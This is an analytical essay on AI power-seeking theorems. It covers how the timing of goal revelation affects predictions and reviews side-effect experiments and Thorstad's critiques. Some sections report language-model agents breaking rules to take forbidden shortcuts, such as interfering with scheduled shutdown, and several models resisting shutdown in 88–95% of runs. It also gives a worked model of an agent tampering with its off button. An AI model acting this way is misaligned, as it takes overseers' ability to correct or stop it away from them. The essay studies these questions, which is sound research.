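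Without a toll, the experiment is much weaker. Informed agents go right for two-thirds of goals, so seeing an agent go right once favours an open goal over a known one by odds of only three to two. An agent that will never see its goal is indifferent, but it might go right every time because of how it breaks ties, and would then look like an agent waiting for its goal. If A is available on both sides, going right without a toll suits every goal, so informed and waiting agents may behave identically.

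One can also measure how much the first move depends on the goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses the mutual information between an agent's goal and its trajectory, which is the average drop, in bits, in an observer's uncertainty about the goal after watching the agent act. The mutual information is zero if the agent's policy ignores the goal.

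When this measure is applied only to the first move, with a toll of 0.1, an optimal agent that has seen its goal scores about 0.99 bits, out of a maximum of one bit for a choice between two roads. An agent that hasn't seen its goal scores zero. But a score of zero doesn't establish that the goal is open, because an agent that has seen its goal also scores zero if it acts from a fixed habit or if the same first move suits every goal.

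### What a map of POWER leaves out

The computations closest to the theorems are maps of POWER on small grids. For example, on a three-by-three grid, the agent can stay put or move one square in any of four directions, and each square's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the agent cares almost only about the next step, its POWER at a square is about the average of the best reward it can reach in one step. From the centre it can reach five squares, counting the centre itself, so its POWER there is about 5/6. Its POWER is about 4/5 in the middle of an edge and 3/4 in a corner.

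As the agent becomes more patient, all nine figures approach 9/10, because it can reach its favourite square from anywhere and a short trip hardly matters. The centre stays slightly ahead because trips from there are shorter. Mazes show the same effect on a larger scale. With a discount rate of 0.01, POWER is high at every junction and low at every dead end. At 0.99, it is highest at the few squares closest to the middle of the maze, and a junction at the edge loses its advantage.

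These maps confirm that the formula matches an intuitive idea of being well placed, but they don't show where a particular agent will go. A very patient agent with a known goal walks to its favourite square and stays there. On the small grid, that square is the centre for only one goal in nine, and a corner, where POWER is lowest, for four in nine.

Such an agent may still cross the centre. Four of the six shortest routes between opposite corners run through it, so an observer could easily mistake an agent on its way to a corner for one seeking POWER. To see a difference in timing, the observer would have to tell the agent that its goal will arrive at, say, step ten. An agent that defers to the coming goal should then go to the centre and wait there, while one that already has a goal has no reason to wait anywhere but its favourite square. The map is the same for both agents because it depends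 on the grid, the discount rate and the reward distribution, not on how any agent actually behaves.

### Agents that face a second goal

Some experiments come closer by giving an agent one task and then, in some form, a second. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, wanted agents to finish a job without doing needless damage. They reasoned that damage matters because we may later want something else done in the same place. So besides its ordinary reward, the agent received a bonus that grew with how quickly it could reach a randomly chosen state of the world from its current one.

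In one grid, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, and a slightly longer path pushes it aside to where the agent can still move it. Agents without the bonus took the shortest path, and agents with it took the longer one. In a harder grid with two boxes and two coins, agents without the bonus caused two irreversible effects per episode, and agents with it caused none.

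Another agent got a bonus for only one future task, returning to the starting state. It pushed the box into the corner, because it couldn't get back to the starting state whichever way it moved the box. This agent protected an option only if its one future task required it, whereas the agent with a bonus for many possible tasks kept the box out of the corner.

The bonus also made agents interfere with what people were doing. In one grid environment, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a human, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent took the dish off the belt so that it would still be available for later tasks. Krakovna and colleagues removed this incentive by rewarding the agent only for tasks that would still have been possible if it had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing.

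The comparison holds the grid fixed and changes whether the agent's reward includes unknown future tasks. This is close to a timing experiment, but the future tasks are simulated, and no second goal arrives during the episode. The bonus for future tasks is part of a fixed reward function that the agent has from the start. Announcing that no second task was coming wouldn't change which actions earn the most reward under that function, whereas an agent waiting for its goal would stop making sacrifices to keep its options open. The experimenters also determined how much the agent sacrifices, because they chose the largest bonus that still let it complete its current task.

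*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) tested agents whose goal actually changed during an episode. The agents had trained in XLand, a huge family of simulated worlds with objects, ramps and other players, where each agent kept the same goal for a whole episode. For the test, the experimenters took 500 simple tasks, made the episodes 50% longer, and changed the agent's goal after the first third.

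After the switch, the agents scored almost exactly as well as agents whose internal state the experimenters had reset at that moment, as if the episode had just begun. So these agents could take up a new goal quickly. This doesn't show whether they had prepared for one, and the experimenters ignored performance before the switch. The agents also had no reason to prepare, because training had never included a change of goal.

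The XLand training worlds had no regions an agent couldn't leave. When the experimenters put agents in a world with a chasm, the agents fell in and stayed trapped, even though their goal was on the other side. An agent that has never permanently lost an option may fail to protect its options even when its goal is open. Any test at a fork therefore has to establish beforehand that the agent knows it can't turn back.

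*DynaMITE-RL* (2024) describes a task in which the reward moves between two locations on a five-by-five grid during each episode. The episode is divided into sessions, and each time a new session starts, the reward has an 80% chance of moving to the other location. The agent gains 1 at the rewarded location and loses 0.1 on all other steps.

Here the agent does have reason to expect a change, and the small loss per step discourages it from walking about. But it can still reach either location from the other, so a wrong guess means only a short extra walk. One can also just as well say that the agent always wants reward and is unsure where the reward is, which would make it uncertain about the grid rather than its goal.

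A literature search found no experiment that keeps the environment the same and varies whether artificial agents receive a given set of goals before acting, after acting or never. One may exist, but published results in this area mostly test whether agents can adapt to a new goal, which is easier to score than whether they anticipated it.

Some experiments on people vary when the goal is revealed. Wong and Haith (2017), in *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, had people reach quickly for a target 20 cm away. Some trials had one target from the start, and others had two, with the true one lighting up only after the hand had moved 4 cm. Aiming between the two keeps both within reach. At slower speeds, people did this in 75.6% of two-target reaches, and succeeded 74.5% of the time, against 48.3% when they aimed straight at one target. At faster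 speeds, which left less time to correct course, aiming between the targets succeeded only 34.9% of the time, against 44.7% for aiming at one, and people did it in 15.7% of reaches. So people mostly kept both targets within reach when doing so helped. However, some participants never aimed between the targets, and slow reaches towards a single known target also leaned towards the middle. Alhussein and Smith (2021), in *Motor planning under uncertainty*, point out that the need for speed may have pushed people into choosing a target before they moved. Their own experiments, which used forces on the hand and virtual obstacles, still found that people pick the movement that best suits the uncertainty, rather than blending a separate plan for each target. These studies are weak evidence about machines, because the uncertainty usually lasted a second or so and concerned two visible targets, and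 an artificial agent will hedge in this way only if its training or planning leads it to.

### Language-model agents that already have a task

Recent studies of language models instead test whether a model with a task will break rules to complete it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models as agents on seven realistic computer jobs. Each job had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as taking extra resources or interfering with a scheduled shutdown, and most versions forbade the shortcut. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two models accounted for 57 of those cases, and two others never took it.

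The opening prompt gave each model its job, so its assigned goal was fixed before it acted. Models took the shortcut more often when the job needed it. They took it in 4 of 210 runs of the ordinary version and in 37 of 210 runs where the approved procedure couldn't succeed. Telling the models that success was critical didn't change the rate.

The comparison most relevant to timing is between two versions in which the rules permitted the shortcut, but it helped with the job in only one. Agents took the shortcut in 17 of 210 runs when it helped and 1 of 210 when it didn't, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. An agent that gathered resources in case some later goal needed them would have had a reason to take the shortcut in both versions.

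That is consistent with agents pursuing their current task, though it doesn't rule out other explanations. The jobs were short and self-contained, and the agents had little reason to expect another. One job offered a way to leave unapproved notes for future sessions, which is fairly close to preparing for unknown tasks. That job and three others accounted for only 13 of the 86 cases.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also reviewed the record of each case. In 83 of the 86, they found evidence that the shortcut was aimed at the task. In 78 of those, the agent connected the shortcut to the task in its text, and in 74 it had tried the approved procedure first. They treat such text as fallible evidence, since a model's account of its behaviour may not match what caused it. They also say that such behaviour doesn't by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis.

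None of this work varies when the task arrives, but doing so wouldn't be hard. A test could use harmless files and repeat the earlier case of the assistant deciding whether to delete old files overnight, with the same 20% chance of needing them and the same loss of 1 if they are needed but gone. If the assistant sees the task before it decides, it should keep the files only in the fifth of runs where the task needs them, whether the storage saved by deleting them is worth 0.1 or 0.3. If it sees the task only the next morning, it should always keep them when the storage is worth 0.1 and always delete them when it is worth 0.3. If it knows that no further task will come, it should delete them in both cases.

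### Other explanations for paying the toll

An agent can accept a toll to keep its options open even when it isn't waiting for a goal. One cause is habit. Suppose engineers train a network on thousands of forks where the toll is always 0.1 and the goal always appears after the first move. The network learns to go right. If they later show it the goal first, it may still go right, as if it hadn't been given the goal yet.

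The "never" condition helps distinguish an agent that is weighing its options from one that goes right out of habit. Only the first stops accepting a penalty to go right once it knows it will never see its goal. If the training included all three conditions, the network could have learned a separate habit for each, so the test should also use a fork that wasn't in training. With three outcomes on the right instead of two, an agent waiting for its goal should accept a penalty of up to 1/4, a figure it can't have learned by repetition.

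Trained agents have formed habits like this. In one XLand game, an agent could use either of two equally distant spheres, and another player wanted one of them. The more training agents had, the more often they left the other player's sphere alone, even though this didn't necessarily increase their average reward in that game. They had never trained against those opponents, so the tendency must have come from other games.

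Chance is a bigger problem when there is only one agent and nobody can give it new goals, because its fixed goal may happen to favor the side with more options. Suppose it values A at 0.4, B at 0.9 and C at 0.2. It goes right and will accept a penalty of up to 0.5 to do so, which looks like a strong preference for having options. Removing C tests whether the agent wants the options or just B. This agent never wanted C, so it will still accept a penalty of up to 0.5. An agent waiting for its goal would have accepted up to 1/6 for the choice between B and C, but should accept no penalty when only B is on the right. Swapping A and B also works, since an agent that wants B will follow it to the left.

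Some agents have a task and expect it to change. Suppose an agent sees its goal first but knows there is an even chance that the experimenter will draw a new one after its first move, and it cares about whichever goal applies in the end. It goes right if

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(m - a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6} > c,$$

where $m$ is the better of B and C under its present goal, $a$ is the value of A, and $c$ is the toll. That is true for 63% of goals at a toll of 0.1 and 26% at 0.3. Both figures lie between those for an agent with a settled goal and one still waiting for its goal.

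Part of the agent's goal is still open in this case, so calling the result a false alarm would be misleading. The experimenter can detect this case by varying the chance that the goal will change and ensuring that the stated chance is accurate. If the agent's choices move towards those of a waiting agent as a change becomes more likely, the expectation of new instructions explains them. An agent attached to its present goal, like the paperclip maximiser, might instead give something up to prevent the change.

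An agent's errors can also look like hedging. Krakovna and colleagues compared agents that computed the bonus for future tasks exactly with agents that approximated it using a small neural network. In the sushi grid, after the change that removed the incentive to interfere, the exact agents never interfered with the dish, but the approximate ones still did in about one of every twenty episodes.

The "never" condition gives an estimate of how common such errors are. At a toll of 0.1, an agent that will never see its goal can expect 0.5 on the left and 0.4 on the right, so going right is always a mistake. If the agent goes right in 15% of runs in this condition, but in 85% of runs when it expects to see its goal after the first move, error alone is a poor explanation of the difference. Further training should also make the agent go right by mistake less often, while an agent that is waiting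 for its goal should go right more reliably as it improves.

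## Which instrumental-convergence arguments survive when the goal is fixed first

The theorems describe what is optimal in a model. Predicting what an actual agent will do requires further premises, which people who cite the theorems often leave unstated. As a result, two arguments with quite different premises can sound the same.

### From a high average to a prediction

The argument from averages starts from POWER, or from the average optimal value behind it:

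1. Averaged over many possible goals, an agent could achieve more from state $s$ than from any other state it could go to next.
2. An agent goes wherever it could achieve most, averaged over many possible goals.
3. So the agent will go to $s$.

Premise 2 is true of a late-draw agent whose choice doesn't affect the reward it expects before its goal is drawn, but false of most agents that already know their goals. For example, averaged over all the goals people have, an inheritance lets someone achieve more than a vow of poverty does, but a woman who already knows she wants to be a nun takes the vow.

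The conclusion also holds for agents whose goal is drawn before they act if $s$ is the best state for every goal, as in Tarsney's interiority case. But it then depends on the goals agreeing, and a high average is poor evidence that they do. In the earlier table of three goals, the road with the higher average was worse for two of them.

A version of this argument appears in a critic's summary of the theorems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, derives the claim about optimality from the claim about POWER: "Because states with more options have more power, they tend to be optimal." Turner and colleagues prove the two claims separately, and in their appendix example most goals favour the state with less POWER. Rejecting the "because" in Thorstad's sentence is therefore not an objection to the claim about optimality.

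### From most goals to one unknown agent

The argument from counting doesn't mention average value:

1. The agent will do whatever best serves the goal it has.
2. For most goals, going right is best.
3. We don't know which goal the agent has, and each goal counted in premise 2 is about as likely as any other.
4. So the agent will probably go right.

In this argument, the agent may have known its goal all along. Only the observer is uncertain, and "probably" expresses that uncertainty.

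Premise 3 is the weak point. Most six-letter strings aren't English words, but a six-letter string on a page of an English novel almost certainly is one, because novelists don't choose letters at random. Similarly, most goals could favour going right while nearly all the agents people build go left. Anyone using the argument therefore needs a reason to think that the process that produces goals doesn't strongly select for those that favour going left.

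### What changes when the goal comes first

Suppose a hundred travellers have to leave a station, ten for each of ten towns. A branch line goes to one of the towns, and the main line goes to a junction with trains to the other nine. Nobody can come back from either line. Reaching the right town is worth 10 to a traveller, and reaching any other is worth nothing. Each traveller carries a letter that names their right town.

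If the travellers can't open their letters until they have left the station, all hundred take the main line, which gives each of them a nine-in-ten chance of reaching the right town. If they read the letters first, ninety take the main line and ten take the branch. The ten haven't made a mistake, so being cleverer wouldn't change their choice. If agents know their goals before they act, a claim that *every* sufficiently capable agent will resist shutdown therefore can't rest on a calculation that draws the goal afterwards. For the claim to hold, shutdown would have to be bad for every one of those goals.

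The amount travellers will pay also changes, as it did with the toll at the fork. While the letters are sealed, the main line is worth 9 and the branch is worth 1, so every traveller will pay a supplement of up to 8 for the main line. Once they have read the letters, ninety will pay up to 10 and the other ten will pay nothing. An observer who knows only which option most goals favour can't tell how much a given agent would give up for it.

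Thorstad also argues that the case for catastrophe needs agents that want power enough to permanently disempower humanity for it, which is much more than wanting some power. Money would help him with many of his aims, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The theorems do allow for such competing values, since a reward function represents everything the agent cares about. Their count therefore includes agents that wouldn't rob the bank, but it doesn't measure how common such agents will be.

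An agent that knows its goal also keeps fewer options. Suppose reaching the right town is worth 10 to a traveller. A main-line ticket valid for all nine towns costs 5, a ticket valid for only one costs 2, and the branch line is free. A traveller with a sealed letter should buy the nine-town ticket, which is worth 9 to her and leaves her with 4. The single ticket gives her only a one-in-ten chance of reaching the right town, so it is worth 1, which is less than its price. A traveller who has read her letter and needs to reach a main-line town should buy the single ticket, which leaves her with 8 instead of 5. She saves 3 by giving up eight destinations she doesn't want.

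Fixing the goal first makes the agent less inclined to gather resources it has no use for, but also less careful with things that other people value, because keeping options open can mean leaving things intact. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid immediately breaking a vase in a room, since breaking it reduces what the agent can do later. A late-draw agent has that reason to spare the vase, because it may turn out to want the vase, but an early-draw agent that only wants to reach the far side of the room will knock it over if that saves a step.

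### Shutdown without a liking for flexibility

Whether an early-draw agent avoids shutdown depends on whether the outcome it prefers requires it to survive. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a model of this by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. In the model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make others less likely to press it, or press it itself. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it cares only about what results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. He proves that the agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after the button is pressed.

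For example, suppose an agent assigns a value of 0.8 to the best thing it can do while running and 0.3 to being off. It will be turned off with probability 0.5 if it leaves the off button alone, 0.1 if it interferes with the button, and 0.9 if it presses the button. The agent interferes, because interfering is worth $0.9\cdot 0.8 + 0.1\cdot 0.3 = 0.75$, while leaving the button alone is worth 0.55 and pressing it is worth 0.35.

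The calculation doesn't depend on how many outcomes the agent could bring about while running. The agent interferes if there is only one and it is worth 0.8, but presses the button if there are a thousand and each is worth less than 0.3. The number would matter for a late-draw agent, because each additional outcome with an independent value raises the expected value of staying on.

When agents' goals are drawn before they act, an observer still has reason to expect interference because of the number of outcomes, but each agent interferes only to get its favourite outcome.

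*The Veto Variable* bases the argument for persistence on what the goal requires, without counting goals. If a goal requires the agent to operate for some length of time, shutting it down earlier means it achieves less of that goal. This argument holds even when the goal is fixed before the agent acts, but it applies only to goals of that kind. An agent whose goal is to send one message has no such reason to stay on after sending it, and an agent whose goal is to get a bridge built may not need to stay on if somebody else will finish it.

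Some experiments with language models fit this account, though they weren't designed to test it. Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose results Thorstad reviews, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling models to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown.

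The models had their task before they received notice of the shutdown, which would have interrupted it. If they had resisted only because they tended to keep options open, it is hard to see why a clearer instruction would have made so much difference. But the experimenters didn't vary how many options the models would have had by staying on, so the evidence against that explanation is weak. Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from one task in which nothing harmful was at stake.

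A fixed goal can also include a willingness to stop when asked. Thorstad describes how his dog obeyed when he told it to drop something it would rather have eaten. He distinguishes what an agent prefers outright from what it prefers given a request. An agent could have both preferences before anyone makes the request, so when it complies, it is following the goal it already had.

### Permutations of a goal the agent doesn't have

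Thorstad's sharpest objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* is to the argument from counting. He imagines an agent that can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms. In the left-hand room, it can settle in one state or alternate between two. In the right-hand room, it can settle in either of two states. The agent assigns a value of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of the two left-hand states, 1 to each of the two right-hand states, and 0 to each of the three states it can only pass through.

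This agent will shut itself down. If someone rearranged the values, it might enter one of the rooms instead. A direct count shows how many rearrangements have that effect. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average, shutdown is the single best choice in 321 of the 1,680 different arrangements, or about 19%. Thorstad's objection is that this doesn't tell us how the agent behaves, since "this agent maximizes her values and not involutions thereof". (An involution is the kind of permutation that swaps some pairs of states and leaves the rest alone.)

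Thorstad's objection that permuted goals have no influence on the agent is right about a single agent whose values we know, and the theorem doesn't contradict it. But the objection fits awkwardly with his reading of the reward distribution as the agent's own credences. If an agent were unsure which of several permuted goals was its own, all of them would affect what it should do. They have no influence only if the agent already knows its goal. So his reading suggests that the goal is drawn after the agent acts, while his objection assumes that it is drawn before.

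Turner and colleagues describe the distribution as an observer's prior beliefs, and Thorstad also writes at one point of credences that "we might have". If we read the distribution this way throughout, the objection no longer depends on what motivates the agent. The objection is then that we need a reason to treat the permutations of a goal as evidence about which goal an agent is likely to have.

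Thorstad himself gives the best reply, which is that the permutations may represent goals that training could have produced. An agent that wants to shut down would then be a lucky result, because a slightly different design or training environment would have given it one of the other permutations, most of which favour staying on. If people train many such agents, they should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. Every agent in this reply has its goal before it acts, so the reply doesn't depend on drawing the goal afterwards.

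Thorstad answers that training doesn't make all the permutations equally easy to reach. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a man who wants to rob old ladies, but Thorstad denies that he could easily have become that man. Adding more crimes to the list raises the share of permutations that put a crime first, but it hardly changes his chance of becoming a criminal. The share is three-quarters when the four outcomes are helping, robbing, blackmailing and murdering, and 99% when the outcomes are helping and 99 crimes.

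This is a strong argument against giving every permutation equal weight, but its example is favourable. Most upbringings deal directly with robbing people, and Krakovna and Kramar count only training-compatible goals, so their count would already exclude the goal with those two values swapped. That leaves open how the agent ranks unfamiliar outcomes, which training affects only through how the agent generalises.

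Thorstad thinks that even there, a superintelligent agent would need only an imperfect capacity for moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That is mainly a claim about what the agent could work out, and the agent might reach this conclusion without caring about it. In an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation. He grants that someone could argue that capable agents will lack the motivation, but insists that they have to make that argument.

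The earlier paper makes the same demand about designers. People want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, so a theorem that leaves out those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgement. Turner and colleagues say that designers may find it hard to specify a reward function that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking, even when they try. If true, this would support the counting argument, but they offer it only as a possibility, and their theorems don't model how anyone chooses a reward function.

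Another of Thorstad's objections to the weights concerns what the count treats as separate outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it.

Suppose there are three lasting outcomes outside. Staying out is best in three-quarters of the arrangements if there is a single shutdown state, but going in is best in three-quarters of them if Dreamland has nine states. Yet a sensible agent might value all nine states about equally. In that case Dreamland counts as one outcome again, and three-quarters of goals favour staying out.

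Thorstad concludes that defenders of the theorem have a choice. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, which would make the danger easy to fix. Or they can say that agents would value similar states similarly, which means giving up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. The second choice may give up less than he suggests, because one could count groups of similar states instead of single states. But that requires deciding which differences matter to the agents that training produces, which can't be done from the mathematics alone. The difficulty is the same whether the agent learns its goal early or late. An agent that learns its goal late would have an expected value of 9/10 in a Dreamland with nine independent values and only 1/2 in one where all the values are equal, compared with 3/4 outside.

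### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goal

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) addresses a different dispute with a similar name, about whether a rational agent has to preserve its current goal. Bostrom includes goal preservation in his list of convergent aims because an agent whose goal changes will probably stop working towards the old one.

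Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, which requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. Once an agent has abandoned a goal, it is no longer required to take any means to that goal. They conclude that abandoning a goal doesn't in itself violate means-rationality.

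A critic in the online discussion of the paper adapts one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that if she doesn't press a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish the wall. On the paper's view, she isn't irrational if she leaves the button alone, because she paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and no longer has it by the second.

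The critic replies that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue at that point and knows that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this "delay objection" and answer that the wall goes unpainted only after she has lost the goal, so she never fails at a goal while she has it. The critic responds that means-irrationality is failing to take a necessary means, even if the resulting failure comes later. That seems right if keeping a goal counts as a means to it, but Southan, Ward and Semler make an exception for this means.

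Southan's comments in the discussion narrow the disagreement. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and claims only that means-rationality doesn't forbid giving the goal up. He doesn't offer the argument as a prediction of what agents will do. He also writes that the name "timing problem" comes from an earlier version that was more about timing. In a reply to another commenter, he says the paper has "a narrow target" and finds it plausible that AI systems will preserve their goals for other reasons.

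This dispute doesn't affect the agents in the power-seeking theorems, because the definition of optimal value uses one reward function to score the agent's whole future, including anything it does after its goal changes. If Marian scores a finished wall at 1 and an unfinished one at 0, and chooses as those agents do, she presses the button. Whether it would be irrational not to press it is a separate question, which matters to someone who hopes, as Bostrom did, to predict the behaviour of very unfamiliar agents from their rationality alone.

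### An agent that expects a new goal

Another commenter in the same discussion distinguishes agents that judge the whole future by their present goal from agents that judge each later moment by the goal they will have then. This difference determines whether an agent that expects its goal to change is in the same position as one whose goal arrives after it acts.

Suppose one of the travellers has read her letter, which names the town on the branch line. She knows that the sender may replace it just after she leaves the station with a letter equally likely to name any of the ten towns, and she wants to reach whichever town the final letter names. If the chance of a replacement is $q$, the branch line takes her to the right town with probability $1 - 0.9q$ and the main line with probability $0.9q$. She should take the main line if $q$ is above 5/9 (about 56%).

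If a replacement is more likely than that, all hundred travellers take the main line, as they did with sealed letters. But this only partly restores the late draw, because how much each traveller will pay still depends on their present goal. If the chance of a replacement is 60%, this traveller will pay a supplement of up to 0.8 for the main line, while one whose letter names a main-line town will pay up to 8.8. With sealed letters, both would have paid up to 8.

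Suppose a traveller cares only about reaching the main-line town named in her first letter, but knows that she will follow a replacement letter if one arrives. With a 60% chance of a replacement, an ordinary main-line train gives her a 46% chance of ending up in that town. A through train that doesn't stop at the junction would take her there for certain. She should be willing to pay up to 5.4 more for the through train because it prevents her from changing her destination later.
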